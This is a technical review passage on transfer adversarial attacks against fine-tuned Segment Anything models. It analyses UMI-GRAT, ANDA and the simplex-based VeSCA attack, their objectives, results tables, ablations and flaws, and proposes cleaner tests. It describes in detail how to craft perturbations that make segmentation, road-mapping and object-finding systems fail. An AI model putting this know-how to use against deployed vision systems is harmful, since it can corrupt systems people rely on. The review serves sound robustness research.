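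Still, "distance" can refer to the images or the task, and these tests don't separate the two. Pictures of shadows are ordinary photographs too, but the task is unusual because a shadow isn't an object. The shadow and camouflage models use the same encoder and the same kind of adapter, so the contrast between them suggests that a new task can change the gradient's direction even when the images are familiar. The medical model differs from both in its images, task, encoder size and tuning method. With only one model for each task, nobody can tell how much each factor contributes. A clearer test would fine-tune the same encoder in the same way on datasets increasingly distant from SA-1B, and measure the cosine between the public and private gradients each time.

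Another result suggests that UMI-GRAT's advantage is not specific to fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues computed perturbations on one size of SAM and tested them on the others, using 500 images from SA-1B. The table gives the overlap with the correct masks, out of 100, so a lower score again means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate → target | MI-FGSM | UMI-GRAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 24.12 | 9.27 |
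| ViT-B → ViT-H | 34.96 | 15.41 |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 21.11 | 23.05 |
| ViT-L → ViT-H | 25.10 | 28.67 |
| ViT-H → ViT-B | 29.35 | 25.26 |
| ViT-H → ViT-L | 24.71 | 18.12 |

None of these targets is a fine-tuned version of its surrogate, and all of them have the same task and data. UMI-GRAT still transferred better from ViT-B and ViT-H, although slightly worse from ViT-L. The derivation treats the deviation as old layers plus small changes, which doesn't apply to encoders of different sizes, so something more general must be helping. Possible explanations include disturbing many layers at once and starting from a perturbation learned from 20,000 images.

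Xia and colleagues tested the method only on models fine-tuned from SAM with LoRA or adapters. They did not test the hardest case, full fine-tuning, which can change every $J_i$ directly. Pulfer and colleagues found that perturbations from the public encoder mostly stopped working after full fine-tuning, so a search designed to tolerate gradient deviation ought to show its greatest advantage there.

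In later work, *Adversarial Transfer Attacks on Weak Block of SAM Downstream Models*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025) keep the gradient robust loss but concentrate the attack on the most vulnerable module of SAM's encoder, which they find using feature similarity. They report gains over earlier attacks on the same three kinds of task: medical, shadow and camouflage segmentation.

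## Describing a vulnerable region by a geometric shape

UMI-GRAT and earlier attacks produce a single point in the space of allowed perturbations. Fine-tuning can make that point harmless even if the private model still fails at many points nearby. Some attacks therefore look for a set of perturbations that make the base model fail, describe the set by a simple shape, and use a perturbation from inside it to create the adversarial image. Researchers have tried two shapes, the Gaussian distribution and the simplex.

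### Sharp and flat maxima

Suppose the base model's loss has two peaks within the budget, far apart. The sharp peak reaches 1.0 and falls by 0.2 for every level (out of 255) that the image moves away from it. The broad peak reaches 0.7 and falls by 0.02 per level. An attack that maximises the base model's loss will end at the sharp peak. If fine-tuning then shifts both peaks by four levels, the loss drops to 0.2 at the sharp peak's old position but is still 0.62 at the broad peak's old position. If a loss of 0.5 is enough to make the model fail, only the perturbation at the broad peak's old position transfers.

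*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) makes this argument about transfer attacks in general. Its remedy is to judge a perturbation by its weakest neighbour. In the notation used here, the attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \min_{\|n\| \le \rho}\; L(x + \delta + n),$$

where $n$ is the "reverse" perturbation, which tries to undo the attack, and $\rho$ limits its size.

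A network whose weights lie at a flat minimum of the training loss tends to do better on new data. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) suggests by analogy that a perturbation at a flat maximum of one model's loss may work better against new models, and reports the first experiments to support this. Flatness isn't enough, since a region of low loss can also be flat. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that the attack also has to stay strong, and that achieving both is hard.

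The theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) adds the condition that the surrogate and the target must not differ too much. A lightly fine-tuned model should meet this condition better than an unrelated one. But fine-tuning changes the weights, not the image, so a shift of the peaks only roughly describes its effect. A peak can also shrink or vanish, and flatness on the base model does not prevent this.

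### A Gaussian fitted to the gradients

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning*, describe the set of good perturbations by a Gaussian distribution. Their attack, ANDA, makes 25 altered copies of the current image at each step and computes a gradient for each copy. It fits a Gaussian, with mean $\bar\delta$ and covariance $\sigma$, to the gradients collected along the way. The attacker can take the last step along the mean, or draw random directions $\delta_m$ from the Gaussian and make many adversarial images:

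$$x'_m = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_{T-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\delta_m)\big), \qquad \delta_m \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar\delta, \sigma).$$

All these images share the point $x_{T-1}$, the attack's position before its last step, and differ only in that step. Fang and colleagues used a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6, so any pixel differs by at most 3.2 levels between two sampled images. The Gaussian describes directions, and the images it produces form a small cluster within the much larger region the budget allows.

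A second version, MultiANDA (Qin and colleagues call it MANDA), runs ANDA five times from slightly different starting points, draws once from each of the five resulting Gaussians, and averages the draws. An average of independent Gaussian draws follows a single, narrower Gaussian, so MultiANDA gives a steadier estimate of one direction and doesn't describe several regions. For example, if a pixel's gradient has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4 in all five runs, a single draw has the opposite sign to the mean 31% of the time, and the average of five draws 13% of the time. Fang and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of Gaussians, which could cover several separate regions, but sampling from a mixture means picking one Gaussian at random and drawing from it.

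Both versions transferred well between ImageNet classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 58.5% of images, compared with 95.6% for ANDA and 96.5% for MultiANDA. Much of the gain may come from the altered copies. VMI-FGSM, an attack that also averages gradients over many samples, reached 75.3%, which rose to 91.1% when Fang and colleagues added a richer set of image transformations. ANDA stayed at 95.6% with the same transformations. The target models did not start from the surrogate's weights, so these tests did not measure inheritance.

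### Simplices, from weights to images

A simplex with vertices $x_0, \dots, x_{M-1}$ is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$S = \Big\{ \sum_{m} \omega_m x_m \;:\; \omega_m \ge 0,\; \sum_m \omega_m = 1 \Big\}.$$

A simplex with two vertices is a segment, one with three is a triangle, and one with four is a tetrahedron. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices, which may share vertices, edges or faces.

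The idea of training a simplex comes from work on network weights. When researchers train the same network twice from different random starts, they get two different sets of weights with low loss. Earlier work had found curved paths between such solutions along which the loss stays low. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that the paths belong to larger solid regions. They kept the trained solutions fixed and added connecting points one at a time. They trained each new point to minimise

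$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} L(\phi_h) - \lambda \log V,$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_H$ are networks sampled from the simplices and $V$ is the total volume. The first term keeps the loss low throughout the shape, and the second makes the shape large.

Benton and colleagues also used volume to estimate the dimension of the region. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, they could add ten connecting points, but the eleventh made the volume collapse from as much as $10^5$ to about $10^{-4}$. The collapse means the new point lies almost in the span of the old ones, so the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. Sampling networks from a simplex and averaging their predictions improved accuracy. In an ensemble of three networks, replacing each network with samples from a triangle reduced the error from about 6.2% to 5.7%.

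*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies the idea to inputs. The model stays fixed, and the points are images on which its loss is low. A straight line between two such images generally crosses a barrier of higher loss, but optimisation can find a path around it through other images. A barrier can also lie between two adversarial images, so a method has to train the inside of the shape as well as its corners.

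Qin and colleagues' Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack (VeSCA) describes a vulnerable region with simplices whose points are perturbed versions of one image. It looks for points where the loss on SAM's public encoder is high rather than low. Qin and colleagues also borrow Benton and colleagues' argument that using several simplices approximates a Bayesian average over many solutions. That argument applies to averaging the predictions of many networks. VeSCA submits one sampled image to one network, so the benefit does not carry over.

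### Computing the volume

An image has far more dimensions than a tetrahedron, so the usual formula for volume, which needs as many edges as dimensions, doesn't apply directly. The Cayley-Menger determinant avoids the problem by using only the distances between vertices. Mangaldan's *CayleyMengerMatrix* describes the matrix as the squared distances between all pairs of vertices, bordered by a row and a column of ones, with a zero in the corner where the two meet. For $M$ vertices,

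$$V^2 = \frac{(-1)^M}{\big((M-1)!\big)^2\, 2^{M-1}} \; \mathrm{CM}.$$

A right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 makes a good check, since its area is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 6$. The squared distances are 9, 16 and 25, so

$$\mathrm{CM} = \begin{vmatrix} 0 & 9 & 16 & 1 \\ 9 & 0 & 25 & 1 \\ 16 & 25 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{vmatrix} = -576, \qquad V^2 = \frac{-1}{4 \cdot 4}\,(-576) = 36,$$

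and the area is 6. The zero in the corner matters. With a 1 there, the determinant would be 6,624 and the squared area −414.

MathWorld's *Cayley-Menger Determinant* warns that the formula, though exact, can lose accuracy on a computer because large terms nearly cancel. This is most likely when a simplex is almost flat, as every VeSCA simplex is when a new vertex is first added.

### How VeSCA builds its complex

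For each image, with a budget of 10, VeSCA builds four tetrahedra and samples from them:

1. Find a first vertex with ten momentum steps on SAM's encoder.
2. Make three more starting vertices by shuffling patches of the first.
3. Give each starting vertex a second vertex, trained for ten steps so that images sampled from the segment between them have features far from the clean ones.
4. Add a third and a fourth vertex in the same way, now with a reward for volume.
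5. Pick a random point in the complex as the adversarial image.

Step 1 includes what Qin and colleagues call domain re-adaptation. They average the encoder's features over 40 random images from SA-1B, SAM's training collection, and write the average as $\bar f$. The first vertex then maximises

$$\big\|f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta) - f_{\text{enc}}(x)\big\|_1 - \big\|f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta) - \bar f\,\big\|_1.$$

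The first term moves the features away from the clean image, and the second moves them toward the average SAM image. Qin and colleagues argue that the public encoder gives misleading gradients for unfamiliar kinds of images, and that moving such an image toward familiar data corrects this. UMI-GRAT includes a similar step but also needs a universal perturbation learned from 20,000 images.

Taken together, the two terms increase only when a feature moves from its clean value toward the average. Suppose a feature is 2 for the clean image and 5 on average. If the attack moves it to 4, the objective is $2 - 1 = 1$. At 5 it is $3 - 0 = 3$, and at 8 it is still $6 - 3 = 3$. If the attack moves the feature the other way, to 0, the objective is $2 - 5 = -3$, the same as for no change. Step 1 is therefore in effect a targeted attack, like the one by Lei and colleagues, with the average of 40 images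 in place of their threat image. The target features describe no particular picture, which may be part of the reason they confuse a decoder.

The second term of this objective also provides a gradient at the clean image, where the plain feature-space attack has none, so the search can start from that image.

For step 2, Qin and colleagues cut the first vertex into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, rotate each patch by a random angle and rearrange them. SAM normally takes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each patch would be 16 pixels wide, the same width as the patches its transformer uses. The shuffle breaks up the spatial relations that the transformer's attention relies on and gives each tetrahedron a different starting point.

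In steps 3 and 4, the vertices already found stay fixed. The new vertex starts at their centroid, the plain average, and moves to increase

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big\|f_{\text{enc}}(x_h) - f_{\text{enc}}(x)\big\|_1 + \lambda \log V(S),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_H$ are random points in the simplex that the new vertex would complete. Because the average covers these interior points, a vertex gains nothing from being harmful itself if the space between it and the others is harmless. The method still optimises an average, though. A few harmless spots inside the simplex would cost little, whereas the reverse perturbation described earlier looks for exactly such spots.

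The volume term keeps the vertices apart. If the new vertex is at height $h$ above the face formed by the others, the volume is proportional to $h$, so $\log V$ has slope $1/h$. The outward push is strong while the simplex is thin and weakens as it grows. At the centroid, however, $h$ is zero and $\log V$ is minus infinity. The printed algorithm evaluates the term there, so a working version presumably adds a little noise or a small constant first. Qin and colleagues omit the term for the second vertex, saying that the volume formula needs at least three vertices, but the formula also works for two and gives the length of the segment.

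A simple way to sample a simplex evenly is to draw one number per vertex from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum. The resulting weights follow the uniform Dirichlet distribution. The sampling is uniform even on a stretched simplex, because mapping one simplex onto another scales all volumes inside it by the same factor. Benton and colleagues had worried that it might not be. Sampling evenly from the whole complex would also require choosing each tetrahedron with probability proportional to its volume, and Qin and colleagues do not specify how they choose.

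### Whether the complex stays within the budget

A weighted average of allowed perturbations is itself allowed. If no vertex changes pixel $i$ by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Big|\sum_m \omega_m \delta_{m,i}\Big| \le \sum_m \omega_m |\delta_{m,i}| \le \varepsilon \sum_m \omega_m = \varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose a pixel is 100 in the clean image and 110, 106, 94 and 108 at the four vertices. With weights 0.125, 0.375, 0.05 and 0.45, the pixel is 106.8 in the sampled image, which is within the range from 90 to 110.

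Averaging also weakens the perturbation wherever the vertices differ. If the four vertices were unrelated patterns of +10 and −10, the typical (root-mean-square) change would be 5 at the centroid and about 6.3 at a random point. Real vertices are more alike, since each new one starts from the average of the others, but a larger simplex still covers more of the budget with weaker perturbations.

The proof requires every vertex to be within the budget, but the published procedure doesn't guarantee this. The objective in the main paper restricts the complex to allowed images, but the pseudocode in the supplement by Qin and colleagues has no clipping or projection. The first vertex stays within the budget of 10 because it is at most ten steps of size 1 from the clean image. The second starts where the first ended and can move another 10, to a distance of 20. The third starts at the average of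 the first two, which can be 15 away, and can reach 25. The fourth can reach about 28.

Patch shuffling can do much more damage because the pseudocode applies it to the whole adversarial image, not just to the perturbation. If a patch with value 60 lands where the clean image has 200, projection would raise the 60 to 190, the nearest allowed value. In a varied picture, most pixels would end up at one edge of the budget or the other, depending on whether the patch moved there was darker or brighter than the clean image. Little of the first vertex's adversarial pattern would survive.

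The code does not settle the matter. The public repository, Seveone's *SAM_VeSCA*, has two commits and a promise to tidy up the code "soon". The results count against the most extreme reading, in which three of the four tetrahedra consisted of scrambled pictures, because the shadow model's error would then probably be much higher than the 13% that Qin and colleagues report. They may have projected the images, or shuffled only the perturbation, without reporting it. Until someone measures the largest pixel change in the final images, it remains possible that VeSCA used a larger budget than the attacks it was compared with.

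### Results on four kinds of system

Qin and colleagues tested VeSCA on the adapter-tuned shadow and camouflage models that Xia and colleagues had attacked, and on two other systems. SAM-Road extracts road networks from satellite images and is scored here by recall, the share of the true network that it finds. Grounded SAM finds objects that a user names and is scored by mean average precision. The camouflage datasets, CAMO and CHAMELEON, are scored by structural similarity. In the table, a stronger attack produces a higher shadow error and lower scores in the other columns.

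| Attack | Shadow error (%) | CAMO | CHAMELEON | Road recall (%) | Grounded SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.01 | 0.847 | 0.896 | 67.9 | 51.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.01 | 0.372 | 0.342 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| BSR | 4.99 | 0.420 | 0.363 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| ANDA | 3.32 | 0.342 | 0.340 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| MANDA | 4.26 | 0.331 | 0.335 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.96 | 0.335 | 0.322 | 22.96 | 32.8 |
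| VeSCA | 13.23 | 0.316 | 0.317 | 20.05 | 28.9 |

VeSCA is the strongest attack in every column, but its lead over the next best is small. The 12.7% improvement that Qin and colleagues claim in their abstract is for road recall, where the lead is largest, and is relative to the recall that remained after UMI-GRAT's attack. VeSCA lowered recall by 47.9 points, compared with 44.9 for UMI-GRAT. Every attack in the table works well on camouflaged objects, which Qin and colleagues suggest is because the images resemble SAM's training data. They don't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the smallest differences, such as 0.317 against 0.322, are due to chance.

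The road model is the most informative target. Qin and colleagues say they tested an unchanged SAM encoder, adapter-tuned encoders and one with all its parameters fine-tuned, which must be SAM-Road. Xia and colleagues had not tested full fine-tuning. Even MI-FGSM, which makes no allowance for fine-tuning, halved the road model's recall, so the encoder kept much of SAM's weakness even though its developers could change every weight. Grounded SAM uses SAM's encoder unchanged, so its scores show how damage to the encoder affects a larger system, not whether a weakness survives fine-tuning.

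### What the ablation leaves out

Qin and colleagues tested the parts of VeSCA on the shadow images. They used DTSI and BSR, two existing ways of altering images, in place of patch shuffling. In the fourth row, they replaced domain re-adaptation with UMI-GRAT's universal perturbation.

| Version of VeSCA | Shadow error (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Complex with DTSI | 5.23 |
| Complex with BSR | 6.01 |
| Complex with patch shuffling | 6.26 |
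| Complex with UMI-GRAT's universal perturbation | 10.76 |
| Complex with domain re-adaptation | 11.52 |
| Complex with domain re-adaptation and patch shuffling | 13.23 |

Domain re-adaptation makes by far the largest difference. Adding it to patch shuffling raises the error by 7 points, while shuffling beats BSR by only a quarter of a point. The fifth row is harder to interpret, because the paper describes it once as using BSR and once as using plain momentum steps.

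Every row of the table uses the complex, so the results don't isolate the shape's contribution. The table lacks a test of a single perturbation with domain re-adaptation but no simplices. A score of about 11% on that test would mean the geometry matters little, while 5% would mean it matters a great deal.

Two indirect comparisons suggest that the complex contributes modestly. BSR alone, as an ordinary attack, gave an error of 4.99%, and the complex with BSR gave 6.01%, about one percentage point more. This is only a rough guide, because the two attacks use BSR differently. In the other comparison, both attacks started from the same universal perturbation, and UMI-GRAT's search for a single point with its gradient robust loss did better than the complex's search for a region, with an error of 11.96% against 10.76%.

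According to the supplement by Qin and colleagues, the shadow model's error rises as the weight on volume increases to 0.1, so rewarding larger volume seems to help the attack. The error also rises with the number of vertices per simplex, up to five. Too many simplices weaken the attack, which they attribute to samples drifting away from SAM's training data. Using more than 40 SA-1B images makes little difference. Qin and colleagues chose these settings by measuring the shadow model's error, which an attacker without access to that model could not do, and they used the same dataset for the main results. VeSCA's lead on shadows may therefore be slightly overstated, but the other datasets were not used for tuning.

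### The centre and random points

If a shape describes a vulnerable region well, points throughout the shape should be harmful. Qin and colleagues compared the damage to fine-tuned models from each shape's geometric centre with the damage from five random points in the shape. For VeSCA, the average gap between the centre and the random points was largest on CHAMELEON, at about 11%, and below 10% on most other measures. MANDA had larger gaps on every task. Qin and colleagues conclude that VeSCA finds a flatter region and that simplices describe the vulnerable region better than Gaussians do.

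This is the best evidence for VeSCA as a description, because it concerns many points in the shape and their effect on the private models. Whether it shows that the region is flat depends on how far apart the points are, since any region looks flat over a small enough distance. This probably favours VeSCA, because MANDA's samples differ only in the last step, which is two levels per pixel with ten steps under a budget of 10, while a VeSCA vertex can move up to ten levels from where it started. A smaller gap over a wider spread would be a real difference. But Qin and colleagues do not report the distances or volumes, and without projection the spread could include points outside the budget.

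An average gap can also hide points that have no effect on individual images. If nine random points in ten were as harmful as the centre and the tenth did nothing, the average damage would be 10% lower than at the centre. The share of sampled points that make the private model fail on each image would show how much of the region is harmful.

### Running time

Qin and colleagues report average times "per image-iteration" of 0.37 seconds for MI-FGSM, 0.48 for UMI-GRAT, 1.07 for VeSCA, 1.36 for ANDA and 3.12 for BSR. UMI-GRAT's figure excludes the time spent training its universal perturbation, a step VeSCA does not need.

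VeSCA takes many more steps than MI-FGSM, although these figures make it look only about three times as slow. The first vertex takes ten steps, and the twelve vertices that complete the four tetrahedra take 120 more. At each of those 120 steps, the encoder processes every sampled point. With six points, the number that worked best, it processes 730 images in total, including ten for the first vertex, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

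If the listed times are for a single step, as the heading suggests, VeSCA would take a little over two minutes to make one adversarial image, compared with about four seconds for MI-FGSM. Once the first vertex is found, the tetrahedra don't depend on one another, so four processors could cut this to about 43 seconds. Qin and colleagues point out that the extra computation matters less for a developer testing a system offline, but it does affect the comparison between the two methods. The same computation would allow more than 70 runs of MI-FGSM from different random starts, and nobody has checked how well the best or the average of those runs would do.

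### Three dimensions out of three million

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,145,728 colour values, so its perturbations form a space with that many dimensions. Each tetrahedron has only three dimensions, and the 16 vertices of the complex together span at most 15. The complex is therefore four thin slices of the space, and its volume, which the Cayley-Menger formula measures in three dimensions, does not show how much of the vulnerable region it covers. For comparison, Tramèr and colleagues found about 25 perpendicular directions shared by two small networks, for images of only 784 pixels.

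The slices may not belong to the same region. Each tetrahedron starts from its own vertex and shares none with the others, and nothing in the objective joins them. Benton and colleagues built connected complexes to show that separate solutions belong to one region, and they kept adding vertices until the volume collapsed. The same test on adversarial images would give a lower bound on the region's dimension, but it would need many more than four vertices, each adding to the running time.

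This hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one harmful image, but it matters for the claim by Qin and colleagues that VeSCA explicitly characterises the vulnerable region shared by SAM and its fine-tuned versions. The objective contains only SAM's public encoder, the input image and 40 images from SAM's training data. It therefore describes part of $V_b(x)$, the set of perturbations that make the base model fail, and uses a feature distance in place of actual failure. Qin and colleagues infer afterwards, from the scores of the fine-tuned models, that some of this part also lies in $V_t(x)$.

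A direct test would sample a few hundred points from each complex, run both models on each point, and count how many make both fail. Repeating the count with points outside the complex, at the same distance from the clean image, would show whether the complex captures the part of the region where both models fail or whether most strong perturbations of SAM's encoder transfer just as well.

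## What the evaluations show about shared regions

The evaluations by Xia et al. and Qin et al. rely on five measurements, which support different parts of the claim that SAM and a fine-tuned model share a vulnerable region. Neither group counted how many points in a region make both models fail.

| Measurement | Models involved | What a good result establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in task performance | fine-tuned model | The perturbation harms the fine-tuned model |
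| Gap in feature distance | both encoders | The perturbation affects both encoders to a similar degree |
| Cosine between perturbations | both encoders | Attacks on the two models change the pixels in similar ways |
| Centre-to-random gap | fine-tuned model | The damage is even across the shape (flatness) |
| Volume | base encoder only | The shape found on the base model is large |

### Harm to the fine-tuned model

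A drop in task performance is the most direct evidence, because it shows that a perturbation computed on the base model makes the private one fail. The studies use several scores:

- Balanced error rate, used for shadows, is the average of the error rate on shadow pixels and the error rate on all other pixels.
- Dice is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas.
- Recall is the share of what is really there, such as roads, that the model finds.
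- Attack success rate is usually the share of test images that the attacked model gets wrong.

A model that marks no shadows at all has a balanced error rate of 50%, since it gets every shadow pixel wrong and every other pixel right. VeSCA's 13.23% is about a quarter of that. Qin and colleagues' figures show that the attacked road model missed most of the network, but not whether it also drew false roads, because recall ignores them.

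Attack success rate can make a weak attack look more effective than it is if it includes errors on clean images, as it does in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. PAP's average success rate against fully fine-tuned DINO models was 23.0%, but the same models got 11.7% of clean images wrong, so the attack probably didn't cause about half of the errors counted as successes. DTA's 88.1% rate on these models includes the same errors, but they make little difference to it. In another test, PAP's success rate against a large model on CIFAR-10 was 0.90%, lower than the 1.38% clean error of a smaller model with the same kind of pretraining.

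A better rate would count only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. If the model gets a share $c$ of clean images wrong and a share $r$ wrong under attack, then the attack spoils at least

$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

of the images that were right to begin with. On the aircraft photographs, PAP's rate against the fully fine-tuned DINO model was 49.7% and the clean error was 34.1%, so the attack spoiled at least 24% of the correctly classified images. The true share is higher if the attack also corrected some errors by accident.

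Nafez and colleagues come closer to measuring an overlap in speech models by reporting how the same perturbations affect the base model and the fine-tuned one. They tested four models in three languages. The table gives word error rates for three of the twelve combinations, including those with the highest and lowest ratios.

| Model and language | Base, clean → attacked (%) | Fine-tuned, clean → attacked (%) | Ratio of the two rises |
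| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | 30.0 → 117.2 | 19.8 → 109.9 | 1.03 |
| Whisper Medium, Polish | 15.3 → 118.1 | 9.6 → 86.7 | 0.75 |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo, Portuguese | 16.9 → 158.6 | 12.6 → 75.8 | 0.45 |

The fine-tuned models kept between 45% and 103% of the damage. These ratios are rough because word error rate counts extra words and can pass 100%, and a further rise means little once a transcript is useless. With errors this frequent, the two models almost certainly fail on many of the same recordings, but the averages don't show how many.

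### Agreement between the two models

Xia and colleagues compare how far the features move in each encoder, but not in which direction. Suppose the clean features are (0, 0) in both encoders, and an attack moves them to (10, 0) in the public encoder and (0, 9) in the private one. The distances differ by only 1, although the two encoders now give the image completely different features.

Qin and colleagues instead measure the distance between the two encoders' features for the same adversarial image, which is 13.5 in this example. Their measure takes direction into account, but it also includes any difference that fine-tuning had already made on the clean image. Subtracting each encoder's clean features first would remove that difference and still account for direction. Qin and colleagues also report how closely the adversarial images resemble SAM's training images. VeSCA's objective pulls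 features toward the average training image, so a close resemblance would be partly a result of the objective itself.

Before fine-tuning begins, the two encoders agree perfectly on every image, including the clean ones, so agreement alone is not a weakness. An attack must also move the features far enough to cause an error, and there is some evidence that larger movements do more harm. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks that made the base model's clean and perturbed features less similar fooled the fully fine-tuned models more often. Nafez and colleagues found that Polish recordings whose internal features moved further tended to have more transcription errors. The speech models in that test had been through defensive training, so the relationship may differ in ordinary fine-tuned models.

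A high cosine between perturbations computed separately on the two models is good evidence of a shared direction, but a low one doesn't rule out a shared region. Tramèr and colleagues found roughly 25 perpendicular directions that fooled both of their digit classifiers. Any two of these directions have a cosine of zero, yet all of them lie in the region where both models are vulnerable.

### Flatness and volume

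A small gap between the damage at a shape's centre and the damage at random points in it means the damage is similar throughout the shape, but the gap would also be zero if no point did any harm. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the task scores, and VeSCA does well on both.

VeSCA finds the vertices on SAM's public encoder, so the volume measures only part of the base model's vulnerable region. Fine-tuning could make half of that part harmless without changing the volume.

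### VeSCA's lead over UMI-GRAT

The 12.7% improvement that Qin and colleagues report is the relative drop in road recall from 22.964% under UMI-GRAT to 20.045% under VeSCA. The same drop is 4.3% of the recall on clean images, and it makes VeSCA's total reduction in recall 6.5% larger than UMI-GRAT's. Because the reported figure is relative to the score under the earlier attack, the same drop would give a larger percentage if that score were closer to zero. Cutting recall from 2% to 1% would count as a 50% improvement. Qin and colleagues list seven such percentages, one for each score, with an average of 6.2%.

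The choice of baseline matters more. Qin and colleagues compared VeSCA with UMI-GRAT used on its own. Xia and colleagues had already combined UMI-GRAT with other attacks, and two of those combinations produced a higher shadow error than VeSCA later did. The table compares the two papers' results. For structural similarity on the CAMO images, a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Shadow error (%), Xia | Shadow error (%), Qin | CAMO similarity, Xia | CAMO similarity, Qin |
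| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| MI-FGSM | 4.31 | 3.01 | 0.331 | 0.372 |
| ILPD | 4.40 | 4.60 | 0.310 | 0.346 |
| BSR | 5.20 | 4.99 | 0.372 | 0.420 |
| UMI-GRAT | 12.46 | 11.96 | 0.329 | 0.335 |
| UMI-GRAT with BSR | 7.00 | – | 0.398 | – |
| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 15.56 | – | 0.321 | – |
| UMI-GRAT with PGN | 33.98 | – | 0.353 | – |
| VeSCA | – | 13.23 | – | 0.316 |

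The shadow figures are not strictly comparable. The clean error is 1.43% in one paper and 1.01% in the other, which suggests that the two groups used different weights, test images or scoring code. Subtracting the clean error leaves 12.2 points for VeSCA, 14.1 for UMI-GRAT with ILPD and 32.6 for UMI-GRAT with PGN, so the order stays the same.

The results of the combined attacks call for some caution. The PGN combination's 33.98% may not be typical, since it did much less damage on a subset of the images. Adding BSR weakened UMI-GRAT on shadows, and an attacker who can't see the target's scores has no obvious way of knowing that PGN will help and BSR will hurt. Still, VeSCA is also a combination, since it adds patch shuffling and a pull toward SAM's training data to its simplices. It also needs more computation, at roughly 730 encoder passes per adversarial image. PGN would need about 160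 over ten steps, assuming the eight samples per step that Xia and colleagues used and two gradients per sample.

The same attack can also score quite differently in the two papers. MI-FGSM's shadow error differs by 1.30 points, slightly more than VeSCA's 1.27-point lead over UMI-GRAT. On CAMO, where lower scores mean stronger attacks, ILPD's score differs by 0.036 even though the clean scores match. ILPD scores 0.310 in Xia and colleagues' tests, which is stronger than VeSCA's 0.316. VeSCA's lead may well be real within Qin and colleagues' setup, but it is no larger than the differences that a change of setup can produce.

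### Faults that a common benchmark exposes

Research on transfer attacks often compares methods under unequal settings, so one can look better than another because it had a larger perturbation budget or more steps, rather than because of its design. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks and tests them on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 16. All untargeted attacks got ten steps, and all targeted attacks got 300.

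Several newer attacks were weaker than older ones. VMI-FGSM, an early improvement on MI-FGSM, averaged a 52.7% success rate across thirteen models, including the surrogate. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues infer that some earlier studies made unfair comparisons, partly because they left out baselines.

They also warn against directly comparing different categories of attack, using old pretrained weights that are easier to fool, keeping adversarial images only as decimal numbers in memory, and leaving computing costs unreported. The last two warnings apply to VeSCA. A weighted average of four vertices usually has fractional pixel values, and saving it as an ordinary image file rounds them. This moves each value by at most half a level, which should matter little under a budget of 10, but saving the image as a JPEG could change it more.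 Qin and colleagues also don't report the total time per image.

The benchmark has a similar problem with clean errors. One of its targets is a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The basic iterated attack had a success rate of 39.7% on this classifier but only 7.5% on an ordinary vision transformer. Most other attacks also scored between 39% and 50% on the hardened classifier, regardless of how well they transferred to other targets. The most likely explanation is that the classifier gets almost 40% of the images wrong without any attack.

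The benchmark's ranking is also a poor guide to how well attacks work on fine-tuned models. PGN averaged 70.6% in the benchmark and MI-FGSM only 38.3%, but Xia and colleagues found PGN slightly weaker than MI-FGSM against the medical version of SAM. They limited PGN to eight samples for efficiency, which may explain some of the reversal. The benchmark also measures transfer between separately trained classifiers, where an attack has to avoid overfitting to the surrogate. A fine-tuned model shares much of the surrogate's structure, so some of that overfitting may not weaken the attack.

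### A direct test of sharing

To test whether a region is shared because of inheritance, a researcher could attack each fine-tuned model from two surrogates, its own base model and an unrelated one. Call the two base models A and B, and suppose that the researcher fine-tunes both on the same data for the same task. The test would have four steps:

1. Choose images that both fine-tuned models handle correctly, and decide in advance what counts as failure.
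2. For each image, find a vulnerable region on A and draw 200 random points from it. Do the same on B.
3. Match the strength of the two sets. They should have the same budget and the same typical change per pixel, and should disturb their own base models equally.
4. Run both fine-tuned models on every point, and on random noise of the same size.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

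| Share of points that cause failure | Model fine-tuned from A | Model fine-tuned from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points from A's region | 62% | 35% |
| Points from B's region | 30% | 55% |
| Random noise | 4% | 3% |

Most of the region found on A (62%) also harms the model fine-tuned from A. The figure for the unrelated surrogate is 30%, so part of the overlap is not due to inheritance. It could come from similar training data, for example.

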